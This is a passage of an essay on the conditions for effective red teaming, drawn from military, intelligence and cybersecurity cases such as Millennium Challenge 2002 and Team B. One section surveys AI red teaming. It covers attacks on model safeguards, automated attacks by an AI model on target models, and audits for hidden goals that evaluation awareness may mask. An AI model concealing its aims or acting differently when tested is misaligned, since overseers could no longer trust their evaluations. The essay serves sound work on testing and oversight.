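# What Makes AI Red Teaming Effective: Lessons from Military, Intelligence and Cybersecurity Practice

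## What red teaming is and when a test can change anything

Red teaming is the practice of appointing people, called the red team, to attack or challenge an organisation's own systems, plans or beliefs to find weaknesses before they do harm. The blue team is the group whose system, plan or defence is being tested. Armies, intelligence agencies, banks and software companies use red teams, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted both the practice and the name.

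The "red" in "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game used by the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing, using independent teams that imitated attackers to assess the security of classified systems.

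The results of red teaming vary a great deal. Some red teams have changed how a navy operates its submarines. Others have found real weaknesses that led to little change, or have worked under rules that determined the result in advance. The testers' skill explains part of the difference, but it seems to matter at least as much whom they answer to, what they may examine, who has to listen to their findings, and what happens afterwards.

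### The Defense Science Board's review

The Defense Science Board is a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense. In 2003 one of its task forces reviewed the department's red teams, and the Board's chairman summed up their record as "mixed at best". *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the task force's report, defines a red team broadly as any team that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes or assumptions. It sorts these teams into three kinds.

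A red team can act as a surrogate adversary, playing the enemy or a competitor. The Army's opposing force at its training centres does this, as do hackers who try to compromise a network and engineers who invent ways to defeat an American weapon. A red team can also act as a devil's advocate, which criticises a plan and may propose an alternative. The Board's example is the 1998 commission on the ballistic missile threat, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, which examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions. The third kind of red team is an advisory board that offers its sponsor independent judgment and serves as a sounding board. Its members often have senior experience elsewhere.

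Some kinds of red teaming produce results that are harder to dismiss than others. Someone who has broken into a network can show the stolen file, while a devil's advocate has only an argument, which the people in charge can usually counter with their own. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who interviewed more than 200 practitioners for a 2015 book on the subject, similarly distinguishes "vulnerability probe" from "decision-support" red teaming. In *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, he reports that senior leaders accept tests of their operations far more readily than tests of the assumptions behind them.

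The task force found several typical reasons red teams fail. A team may not take its assignment seriously, and task force members recalled that sponsors had rarely given them a clear objective when they served on red teams. A team may lose its independence to the bureaucracy, or give it up by guessing what the sponsor wants to hear. It may be so far removed from the decision that nobody needs its answer, or have so little contact with the blue team that the blue team treats it as just another outside critic. If its members leak their findings, decision-makers stop trusting them. Red teams that play the adversary may also imagine an enemy who thinks exactly as they do, or be too weak to challenge the blue team.

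The Board put culture first among the ingredients of success, and noted that the organisations most in need of red teaming often have a culture hostile to it. Next came "top cover", meaning support from leaders senior enough that the team can raise unwelcome issues. These leaders have to protect the team's independence while holding it accountable for being relevant, timely and discreet. They also have to ensure that someone considers the findings seriously and can act on them in time, though the Board noted that serious consideration does not imply acceptance. The remaining ingredients were close interaction between the red and blue teams, unusually careful selection of staff, and a "deft touch" in timing. Leaders tend to call in a red team after the money has been spent, when changing course is most painful, but a heavy-handed team that arrives too early can kill a promising idea.

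Both lists reflect a tension between independence and interaction, which the Board treated as the central difficulty. Distance from blue protects the testers' candour but deprives them of detailed knowledge and an audience. Working closely with blue gives them both, but it also risks their capture by blue.

The Board's account of missile defence has examples from each end. For years the agencies responsible ran red teams that worked out what an adversary might build to defeat an interceptor. These teams had hardly any contact with the system's engineers. The threats they identified were used to evaluate the system, but had little effect on the programme compared with the intelligence-based threats that engineers had to design for. Other red teams studied the system's weak points, which required a continuous and detailed exchange with blue. The Board's impression was that the agencies, despite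 good intentions, had found this kind of red teaming hard to achieve and sustain.

The long-running Countermeasures Hands-On Program recruited about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees for each mission and gave them no classified information about the defence. The recruits used commercial software and standard machine tools to build countermeasures, several of which the programme demonstrated in flight tests. The testing was a success, but the Board could not tell whether the programme had made much difference to missile defence.

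### Four conditions, and testing as ritual

Culture is hard to check from outside, because observers tend to infer that it is good when an organization listens to its red team. Four narrower conditions, all of which appear in some form in the Board's lists, are easier to check by looking at a contract, a reporting line or a record of repairs.

*Independence* means the testers can choose their line of attack and report what they find without depending on the people they test. *Access* covers what the testers may see, use and ask about, at what stage and for how long. *Authority* means the testers have a route to someone who can act on a finding and must consider it. *Follow-through* means fixing what the testers found, or formally accepting the risk, and then testing again.

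Authority in this sense does not let a red team give orders. An organisation can also follow through without fixing every weakness. A leader may judge a weakness tolerable, but someone then has to make that decision openly and take responsibility for it.

*Ritual testing* is testing that could not change any decision, whatever it found. A test can uncover many problems and still be a ritual, if everyone was going to carry on exactly as before. If a bad result would have delayed the launch, the test was real even though it found nothing. The US Air Force's red team, as the Board describes it, used a related standard. It counted any case where its data had changed a development plan or an acquisition programme as a success.

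The Board's historical example of a failed exercise comes close to pure ritual. In May 1942, the headquarters of Japan's Combined Fleet spent four days gaming its planned operation against Midway. When the umpires ruled against the Japanese side, the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, overruled them. Someone asked how the carrier force would respond if American carriers appeared on its flank, and the vague reply suggested that no plan existed. Nobody made one, and American carriers did appear there in the battle. Many officers were dissatisfied with the games but kept quiet. The Board took this account from a 1955 book by two former Japanese naval officers, who knew how the battle had ended, so it may be tidier than the event. Even so, it seems fairly clear that the games produced a warning but that no result could have changed the plan.

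### A red team that lasted: the submarine security programme

The Board's leading example of success is a US Navy programme for SSBNs, the nuclear-powered submarines that carry ballistic missiles. These submarines deter an attack only as long as an enemy cannot find them. Rozmus writes in *SSBN Security* that an earlier Defense Science Board task force concluded in the late 1960s that the US lacked the data and understanding to say whether an enemy could find them. Rozmus was a founding member of the programme that followed.

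In a 1968 memorandum, John S. Foster Jr., then the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, argued for making submarine security a separate programme. He proposed giving it its own budget line and partly different staff from those who worked on hunting Soviet submarines. He reasoned that people who worked on both hunting and hiding might drift towards one problem at the expense of the other. Holmboe and Seymour's *APL's Submarine Security Program* gives an insider account of the result. The Navy gave the technical work to the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, which already held a large store of technical and operational data on the submarines, and the Defense Science Board took on technical oversight.

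The laboratory started with a way a submarine might be detected, such as by its noise or its effect on the surrounding magnetic field. Staff listed what nobody yet knew about the effect and designed research to find out, usually ending with full-scale tests at sea. If the threat was not feasible, they documented the work and stopped. If it was, they developed a countermeasure, changed the submarines' tactics or proposed an engineering change. They also revisited old ideas as technology advanced. A remark by the admiral who directed the Navy's sponsoring office in the 1970s hung in a laboratory hallway: "In the absence of understanding, any theory is a threat." Staff judged threats by what the laws of physics would permit, rather than by what intelligence officers had seen the Soviet Union do.

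The Defense Science Board credited the programme's long life to seven principles:

- a strong and widely acknowledged national purpose
- stable and adequate funding
- highly competent people
- access to the details of the target programme
- independence to criticise
- direct accountability to a senior official, outside the submarine programme's own line of management, with the power to take corrective action
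- a strong relationship with the intelligence agencies, without being subordinate to them

Access and independence appear there by name, and the accountable senior official matches authority almost exactly as defined above. Follow-through is not listed separately, but the record shows that the Navy did it. Rozmus lists the potential vulnerabilities that assessments identified between the mid-1970s and 1983: parts of the submarines' radiated noise, the routines for raising periscopes and masts, contaminants in the wake, and certain brief sounds. In each case, he writes, the Navy deployed a countermeasure or a new tactic. In 1985 the Navy set up a companion programme to build and test countermeasures for problems the first one raised. New assessments in 1985 and 1986 found a different kind of weakness. The submarines' way of operating assumed a single surprise attack, which left them exposed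 in a long conventional war. The Navy rewrote its operational plans to address this.

The programme is still running. The US Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) shows $58.7 million spent on it in fiscal 2025 and $65.9 million requested for fiscal 2027.

The accounts of the programme's success come from people who worked in it or oversaw it, and Foster sat on the 2003 task force that praised it. There is no comparable submarine fleet without such a programme to measure it against, and the programme's continued funding does not show that it was effective. The first two principles, national purpose and steady money, may also explain much of its success. The case still carries weight because it lists specific weaknesses and matches each to a specific change.

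Rozmus also identifies a threat the programme missed. John Walker, a spy, spent three years in the submarine operations control centre in Norfolk, Virginia, and the programme had never properly assessed what the loss of top-secret operational data would mean. Its staff had instructions to leave no stone unturned and to take the laws of physics as their guide, but a traitor with a desk job was not a physics problem. Testers can have independence, access and a powerful patron and still examine only what their question covers.

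### Zenko's best practices

Zenko drew much the same conclusions from his interviews. *Red Team*, Cancian's (2017) review of Zenko's book, lists the six practices the book recommends. The boss must support the red team. The team should be "outside and objective, while inside and aware". Its members should be fearless sceptics with finesse, and they should have a wide range of methods. Leaders must be willing to hear bad news and act on it. An organisation should red team just enough, but no more.

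The second of these restates the Board's point about the tension between independence and interaction. The first and fifth cover authority and follow-through. On the first, Zenko says in *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*, an article on the technology news site The Parallax, that a red team without the senior leader's support will not get the money, time or reach it needs. Access has no entry of its own, although a red team needs some access to be inside and aware.

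The advice conflicts on two points. Zenko (2025) argues in *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming* that earlier is always better and that almost anyone can learn the work. The Board warned against heavy-handed red teaming too early, and thought many talented people were temperamentally unsuited to it. Cancian found that the book gives no clear answer on whether the skill can be taught. Zenko was by then a partner in a consultancy that offers red teaming, which may have influenced his advice. His article also describes well how internal reviews create an illusion of vetting: skilled advocates game the process, dissenters go quiet, and leaders inadvertently reveal which answer they want.

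Both sets of advice summarize the experience of practitioners. Neither the Board nor Zenko compared how often red teams succeeded with and without a given feature. Zenko seems aware of the problem. In *Red Team Wisdom From Experts*, he reprints a warning from Gregory Fontenot, the retired colonel who ran the US Army's school for red teamers, that anyone who hears the words "best practices" should run, because the Titanic was built and operated according to them.

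### What the term covers in AI

In AI the term is used even more loosely, for at least four activities. Participants in a workshop on AI testing held by CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and emerging technology, agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods and has no settled best practices. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) also criticises the lack of a coherent theory, and finds that red teaming usually aims for coverage, a view of the whole "harm surface" of a system.

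The most familiar form of AI red teaming is probing for harmful outputs. Testers converse with a model and try to make it produce abusive, false or dangerous text. A second form is measuring dangerous capabilities, for instance whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) could help someone make a biological weapon. These testers try to draw out the model's best performance, and CSET notes that people often use "red teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. Testers may also attack a model's safeguards, the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop people from misusing it. Finally, they may audit a model for goals that training has instilled but ordinary conversation does not reveal.

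A clean result means something different in each case. After probing, it means the model behaved well on those prompts. After a capability test, it means either that the model lacked the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. After an attack on safeguards, it means the defences held against those attackers for the length of the test. CSET suggests that such a test should include a version of the same model without safeguards, so that the testers can see what difference the safeguards make. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, further complicates an audit for hidden aims because it may change how the model behaves.

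What testers find also depends on what they are asked to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods and then ran an experiment on the instructions. They rewrote five real instruction templates from companies, universities and a government institute into 45 versions and gave each version to the same attacking AI model, which made 22,500 attacks on five target models. Instructions that named a risk either very broadly or very precisely produced more successful attacks than those in between. Examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. Because an AI model did the attacking, the size of the effect for human testers remains uncertain. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is a design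 decision. This matters for independence because a company that writes the instructions decides much of what an outside team can discover, even if it never edits the team's report.

A tester with black-box access to an AI model can only send it inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its computations. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) add a third category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training methods, code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. They argue that white-box access allows stronger attacks, better interpretation of the model and fine-tuning, which is further training that may bring out abilities the model does not ordinarily show. They also argue that the developer's documents help auditors decide what to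 target.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence of how the particular system under audit would behave in practice. This is compatible with the view that black-box access is not sufficient, and how much more an auditor needs depends on the question. The Defense Science Board regarded access as something a sponsor could adjust. One missile defence red team consisted solely of British citizens, who worked from foreign and unclassified American sources to find out what an outsider could learn. A black-box attack on a chatbot's safeguards is realistic in the same way, because most people who would misuse a chatbot have only black-box access. This reason does not apply to a search for hidden aims, where testers have no outside attacker to imitate and good reason to examine the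 system's internals.

Majumdar and colleagues think that AI developers have lost much of the original idea of red teaming. They say it began as a way to question a whole undertaking, including whether to go ahead with it, whereas AI companies mostly test finished models for bad outputs. They propose red teaming at two levels. Micro-level red teaming examines the model, while macro-level red teaming examines the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the inception stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Majumdar and colleagues also want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused new problems. Without this follow-up, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". Other critics have made a similar charge, calling it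 "security theater".

The diagnosis is persuasive, and participants in CSET's workshop also worried about testing models apart from the systems they sit in. An attacker's gain from a model depends partly on the network under attack, which no test of the model alone can capture. The remedy is less certain, because Majumdar and colleagues offer an argument and a framework but test neither, and they concede that cybersecurity practice may not transfer well to probabilistic systems. Spreading red teaming over seven stages also makes it resemble general risk management, and a company could easily claim to do it at every stage without making anyone responsible for attacking anything. A narrow test may be more useful than a broad one if someone is required to respond to its findings.

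### Two illustrations in numbers

Simple arithmetic shows why the conditions have to hold together. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a red team has a 60% chance of finding any given flaw. A flaw it finds has a 50% chance of reaching someone who can act on it, and a flaw that reaches that person has a 50% chance of being fixed. The share of flaws removed is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%.

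| Change | Found | Reaches a decision-maker | Fixed | Flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Better testers | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% |
| Everything that reaches the decision-maker gets fixed | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 30% |

Hiring testers who find nine flaws in ten raises the first organisation's share to 22.5%, and even testers who found every flaw would raise it only to 25%. Keeping the original testers and fixing everything that reaches the decision-maker raises it to 30%. If any of the three probabilities is zero, the share is zero. In real organisations, changing one probability may also change the others. A striking demonstration may travel up the hierarchy more easily than a dull one, and a large number of findings may overwhelm the people who make repairs.

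The other illustration concerns a test that finds nothing. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a system has a serious flaw, and let *d* be the probability that the testers would catch such a flaw if it were there. Assume that they never raise a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw after a clean test is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If *p* is 30% and the testers catch 20% of such flaws, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw by only about four points, to 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26%. If they catch 90%, the probability falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%.

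Suppose a company will release the system only if it puts the chance of a serious flaw below 10%. Before any test, it would hold the release back. It should still hold back if the weak test finds a flaw, and also if the result is clean, because the chance of a serious flaw would still be 26%. The weak test therefore cannot change the release decision, however hard the testers work, although a flaw it happened to find could still be worth fixing. A clean result from the strong test would bring the chance below 10%, so that test could change the decision.

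A bolder company might release at any risk below 50%. Then even the weak test could change the company's decision, but only by finding something, which would happen 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2), compared with 27% for the strong test. If the company has promised a launch date and will keep to it whatever the test finds, *d* does not matter.

In practice, nobody knows *d*. CSET warns that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, and that people still take the fact of a test as an assurance of safety. People who do so are assuming a high *d* without evidence. One way to get evidence is to plant known flaws in a system and count how many the testers find. Researchers have begun to do this with AI models under different levels of access.

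## Millennium Challenge 2002: a war game in which the red side was overruled

US Joint Forces Command ran the war game Millennium Challenge 2002 from 24 July to 15 August 2002. The command developed ways for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines to fight together, and it wanted to test its newest ideas against a red team playing a hostile power in the Persian Gulf. Red won the opening battle within minutes. The controllers then restored most of the US, or blue, fleet and over the following days took over red's decisions until blue was certain to win.

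### What the command wanted to test

Congress had ordered the experiment, which took two years to prepare and cost $250 million. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, counts 13,500 participants at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites. The blue team had 350 people under Army General B. B. Bell, and the red team had 90.

The exercise mainly tested "rapid decisive operations", a way of ending a war quickly by attacking the enemy's will and ability to resist instead of wearing down his forces. In *Millennium Challenge 2002*, Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, set out the hypothesis that Blue, an American force of 2007, should be able to carry out such operations against "a determined 2007 enemy" if it had three things. The first was an improved joint headquarters. The second was "operational net assessment", an analysis of the enemy as a system of linked political, economic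 and military parts. The third was planning for "effects-based operations", which start from the change wanted in the enemy's behaviour and use diplomacy, economic pressure and information as well as force. Because the hypothesis specified a determined enemy, testing it required a red side that was really trying to win.

General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to lead red. Van Riper already distrusted the concepts and the command's way of testing them. Zenko reports that in a game the year before, controllers told Van Riper that blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although blue's commander had never known where they were. The command then told Congress that the game had supported effects-based operations. When Van Riper objected, the command promised him a free and honest exercise the next time. Just before the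 2002 game, Kernan said publicly that it was "free play" and that red could win.

Red never had complete freedom. Van Riper listed the limits in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which he finished on 12 August (Van Riper, 2002). The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after the journalist Nate Jones asked for it. Red had to justify every capability it wanted, while blue could use weapons that did not yet exist, including an airborne laser. By Van Riper's count, blue fired 67 more interceptors of one future type than it could have had even if deliveries had come a year early. Red could not start any significant offensive action between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, because the controllers lacked staff for round-the-clock play. The controllers also let blue's ships enter the Gulf unopposed before the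 game began, and rejected red's plans to hinder the ships with mines and missiles.

Van Riper rated most of these limits by how much they would distort the assessment and called several minor, which makes his stronger complaints more credible.

### Red's opening attack

Van Riper played a rogue general who controlled the south of his country. Blue sent an ultimatum with eight demands, the last being surrender, and a deadline of 27 July. The Bush administration had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive attack, and Van Riper concluded that blue meant to invade however he replied. On 26 July he rehearsed his own strike with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and saw no reaction from blue. More amphibious ships came through the straits early the next morning, and he decided to strike first.

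To keep its communications from being intercepted, red sent its most sensitive orders by courier and used flashing lights to signal from control towers to aircraft. Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft under radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. Van Riper told Zenko that the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes". Bell said that red had "sunk my damn navy".

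Accounts differ on how many ships blue lost. Zenko gives 19, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships. Jones also gives 19 in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, while Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026) gives 16. The controllers ruled that red had destroyed only four, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, they reached this figure by working backwards from the smallest fleet blue needed to continue.

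Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, his director of experimentation, gave reasons to doubt the scale of the defeat at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The live ships had to stay in training lanes, and the simulation copied their positions. This put the blue fleet just off red's shore, when the Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

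Van Riper's report contains a partial check on the second point. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had estimated the losses from the missile hits. When he learned that a software limitation had prevented some blue missiles from stopping air-launched weapons, he removed every air-launched hit and counted again. The change saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. His recount did not correct for the fleet's position, so the true toll remains uncertain.

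Blue's failure to see the attack coming is much better established. Cash could see both sides' plans and watched blue's staff miss the signs, although Bell had sensed the danger. Operational net assessment was supposed to warn them, but Cash said that "obviously, it failed". Van Riper quotes an American assessment from mid-July that noted signs of red practising a near-simultaneous sea and air strike on a valuable US ship. The game therefore exposed a weakness in one of the command's central concepts while red was fairly free to act.

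### How the controllers took over red's side

A neutral group called the white cell, led by retired general Gary Luck, ran the game. Kernan told the white cell to refloat the ships. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders about red's forces to red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Messages reproduced in Van Riper's report describe a plan for red to switch on its air-defence radars and absorb blue's strikes. If any radars survived and still threatened the landings, red was to turn them off. Zenko adds that the white cell forbade red to fire on the transport aircraft bringing in blue's troops.

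The rules for night fighting also changed twice. The messages in Van Riper's report show that during the night shift, blue could start combat on land but red could not. Zenko instead describes a rule under which neither side could attack at night, and Jones writes as if the ban on red starting combat covered the whole game.

Van Riper asked on 29 July to use chemical weapons if blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused, saying that this did not fit the character of the general Van Riper was playing. When red's chief of staff asked again on 1 August, the controllers said that blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the game. Two days later they told red that blue's senior mentor would control where red's chemical weapons were. Kernan later gave reporters another reason, that the live landings could not wait for contamination to clear. These reasons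 may all have been genuine, but red had no way to contest them.

By 5 August blue's planners had found they could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands. The controllers told red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue was also hunting red's general, but its sensors could not find him in the simulation, so the controllers supplied his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

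Van Riper had by then given up command, six days into the game. He had complained to Kernan about the conflicting orders, and Kernan had replied that Van Riper was playing out of character. Before stepping down, Van Riper told his team to obey the chief of staff. News reports, including Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002), described him as quitting, but Zenko says he stayed on as an adviser for the remaining 17 days.

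In his report, Van Riper wrote that the result had been "preordained" from at least 31 July and argued that the exercise could count only as training. He gave six copies to the command's senior leaders and heard nothing back. He had e-mailed colleagues about his concerns, partly because he feared that another press release would use his name to endorse a failed concept. Someone passed the e-mail to the *Army Times*, which made the dispute public.

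### Restarting a game and scripting it

The command had a good case for continuing after the fleet sank. Paratroopers and Marines had left their normal training to take part, and the C-17 transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. The experiment covered 11 major concepts, 27 joint initiatives and 46 initiatives from the individual services, most of which had nothing to do with whether the fleet survived. Kernan said that Van Riper did not know about some of these constraints because he had focused entirely on red. Van Riper confirms that he had cut himself off from information about blue and from the controllers' information. This made his play more realistic, but it left him poorly placed to judge which interventions the schedule required.

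These arguments justify restarting the game. Even Zenko, who calls the exercise corrupted, told Jones that an organisation running something so complex would refloat the ships if it had to. A restart loses little as long as the first result stays on the record and red is free to try again. It can also add evidence. Kernan said he would prefer to run such experiments in simulation, where he could reset and repeat them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) compares the affair to the Japanese games before Midway, in which umpires cancelled the sinking of carriers. The harm came from then planning as if the carriers had never been sunk, rather than from returning them to the game.

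The schedule also justifies some scripting. Controllers can reasonably order red not to shoot at a practice parachute drop, as long as nobody later treats the landing as evidence that blue could have landed under fire. Some of blue's equipment could be tested fairly whatever red was allowed to do. For example, a new communications system kept Bell in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders while he flew across the country, except for about 15 minutes.

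Blue's final victory was different, because the script guaranteed it. Let *p* be the probability, before the game, that the concepts would beat a determined enemy. If blue wins with certainty whether or not the concepts work, then by Bayes' rule the probability after the victory is

*p* × 1 / [*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1] = *p*.

The victory therefore tells the command nothing about the hypothesis, however much other information the game produced.

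Some of blue's apparent successes had the same problem. At a review on 1 August, Bell presented a planned raid on a terrorist group as evidence that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the information behind the plan had come from a cell in the control group, and staff connected it to the assessment's database only afterwards.

### What the command concluded

The command's conclusions were sometimes more cautious than its critics often suggest. At the September briefing, Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that effects-based operations and operational net assessment needed more work. But Zenko reports that officials responding to the leak told the press that the game had validated all 11 major concepts. Kernan also insisted in September that "we did not preconceive anything".

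Myers, writing that winter, described red as "aggressive and asymmetric" and judged that the military could carry out rapid decisive operations within the decade if it adopted the command's recommendations. That judgment was close to the claim that the scripted part of the game could not support. Some supporters of the new ideas were uneasy too. According to Slate, a retired colonel told the *Army Times* that he had no quarrel with the concepts but objected to the suggestion that the game had validated them and that it was time to pay for them.

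U.S. Joint Forces Command's 752-page after-action report was not available to the public for years. Zenko dates its release to 2010 and Jones to 2012. In a passage Zenko quotes, the command concedes that red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". It adds that the scripting ensured a blue victory and that the early rule changes may have given blue an advantage. Yet the summary of the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the game "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Jones notes that the command rated the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful".

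The command did record one useful lesson from the attack. In a passage quoted by Just Security, it warned that an enemy with no diplomatic way out may strike first, and that nearby forces should prepare for this. Just Security also criticizes the command for blaming the attack on a "renegade element" in red's leadership, reading the phrase as an insult to Van Riper. That seems to be a misreading, since the scenario had cast his character as a renegade from the start.

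Both the command and Van Riper say the ending was scripted, but they disagree about how much of the assessment is still valid.

### Who controlled the rules

Cash told reporters that his directorate had developed the concepts and his office had designed the experiment. Kernan chose red's commander, ordered the restart, heard Van Riper's complaint and presented the findings. The people who decided how far to restrict red also had a stake in the result, and nobody outside the command had to approve the restrictions or check the conclusions. The test could therefore fail even if both men acted in good faith. Each intervention had some practical purpose, and Cash said that he worked hard to make concepts fail so that he could learn why.

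Red's skill could not make up for this. Van Riper's team had enough freedom at first to find a serious weakness, and he could take his objections to a four-star general, but that general's command owned the concepts. The submarine security programme, by contrast, reported to a senior official outside the management of the submarines it examined. An unclear assignment, which the Defense Science Board lists as a cause of red team failure, added to the problem. Cash saw Van Riper's team as an opposing force for blue to fight and "red teaming" as a separate job of attacking the concepts themselves, while Van Riper thought he was doing both.

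An independent umpire could have refloated the ships and let the paratroopers jump, yet still protected the assessment by recording every scripted event and excluding it from the evidence. Van Riper's report was in effect a first attempt at such a record. The same safeguard would help wherever the owner of a system sets the terms of its test, as when an AI company decides what outside evaluators may examine.

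Bell called the game a "eureka" moment for red teaming, and he estimates that he set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands. But Anderson and Dilegge (2015) write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the credibility of the command that ran the game never recovered. Anderson had served on the red team, and both men have used the game to teach students how not to run a war game.

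## Appointed dissenters in intelligence: Team B and Israel's devil's advocate unit

Intelligence analysts who doubt the prevailing view of an enemy's intentions can seldom prove it wrong in advance, so governments have sometimes appointed people to argue against it. In 1976 the US government let outsiders challenge its estimates of Soviet power, but the organisers filled the main panel with people who already believed those estimates understated the Soviet threat. Israel's military intelligence directorate has had a permanent unit of dissenters since the 1970s. The unit's head reportedly warned the country's leaders about Hamas in the weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023, but the warnings had no effect.

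### The 1976 experiment

A National Intelligence Estimate gives the president the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a major question. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed the estimates had been understating the growth of Soviet strategic weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) is the main official account of what followed. The board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford in August 1975. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, persuaded the board to first examine an estimate already in progress. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and, after further work by a three-member committee, renewed the proposal in April 1976. The committee included John Foster,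 who had earlier proposed the Navy's separate submarine security programme. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed to the experiment.

Three panels of outsiders, together called Team B, received the same data as the agencies' analysts, known as Team A. One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet long-range missiles, and another studied how well Soviet air defences could stop low-flying aircraft. The third studied Soviet objectives and was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Most later writers mean only this third panel by "Team B". Team A had already started on that year's estimate. The two sides worked mostly apart and met formally three times after the panels had written first drafts.

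Members of the advisory board helped choose the panels. Pipes's panel said in its report, which the CIA later released as *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), that the organisers had deliberately picked analysts known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. The panel's advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who had warned of Soviet power since 1950.

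The panel accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. American policy relied on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because neither could survive one. The panel argued that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and were building their forces to do it. It judged them to be "first and foremost offensively rather than defensively minded", and thought they might expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to pursue their aims far more aggressively.

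### How the panel's judgments held up

The panel had a real failure to explain. Senator Malcolm Wallop, in separate views attached to the Senate report, described ten years of estimates that lagged behind events. The agencies first judged that the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as the United States. When it approached the American number, they thought it unlikely to go much higher. When it did, they said it would not seek decisive superiority. The views of analysts who disagreed appeared only in footnotes.

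Some of the panel's own forecasts did worse. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. In her 1993 article *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment*, Anne Hessing Cahn, a historian of the episode, put the actual number at 235. The panel also found no deployed Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound. It thought this was puzzling, given how much the Soviet Union had spent on research, and suggested that such a system might already be in service. Nothing made public since indicates that the Soviet Union could track American missile submarines in this way. People in the Navy's submarine security programme had the same worry, but they could test it at sea.

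The most consequential dispute was over a first strike, a surprise attack that would destroy most of America's land-based missiles. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) notes that Team B's report gave prominence to the idea that the Soviets were seeking this capability. He argues that the outcome of such an attack would have been highly uncertain and that the remaining American nuclear forces would still have been a formidable deterrent, so even a theoretical ability to strike first would probably have brought Moscow no political gain.

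The panel still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and says American analysts still make some of the mistakes it identified. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes a later author who concedes that the panel made errors but says Russian sources have shown it was right "on all the key issues". That seems too generous if the key issues include what the Soviet Union was building. The panel's criticism of past estimates was stronger than its own predictions, and its claim about Soviet intentions is hard to judge because it described what leaders hoped for as much as what they did.

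Pipes (1986) says in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* that one must understand the Team B episode to understand how American strategy moved away from mutual assured destruction. If he is right, the panel was influential, but its influence doesn't show that its conclusions were correct.

### What the Senate found

The Senate committee approved of having outside experts review the estimates and thought Team B had made some valid criticisms, but it criticised how the exercise was carried out. It said that the objectives panel represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion" and that this composition had predetermined the outcome. The panel also spent much of its effort attacking far older estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

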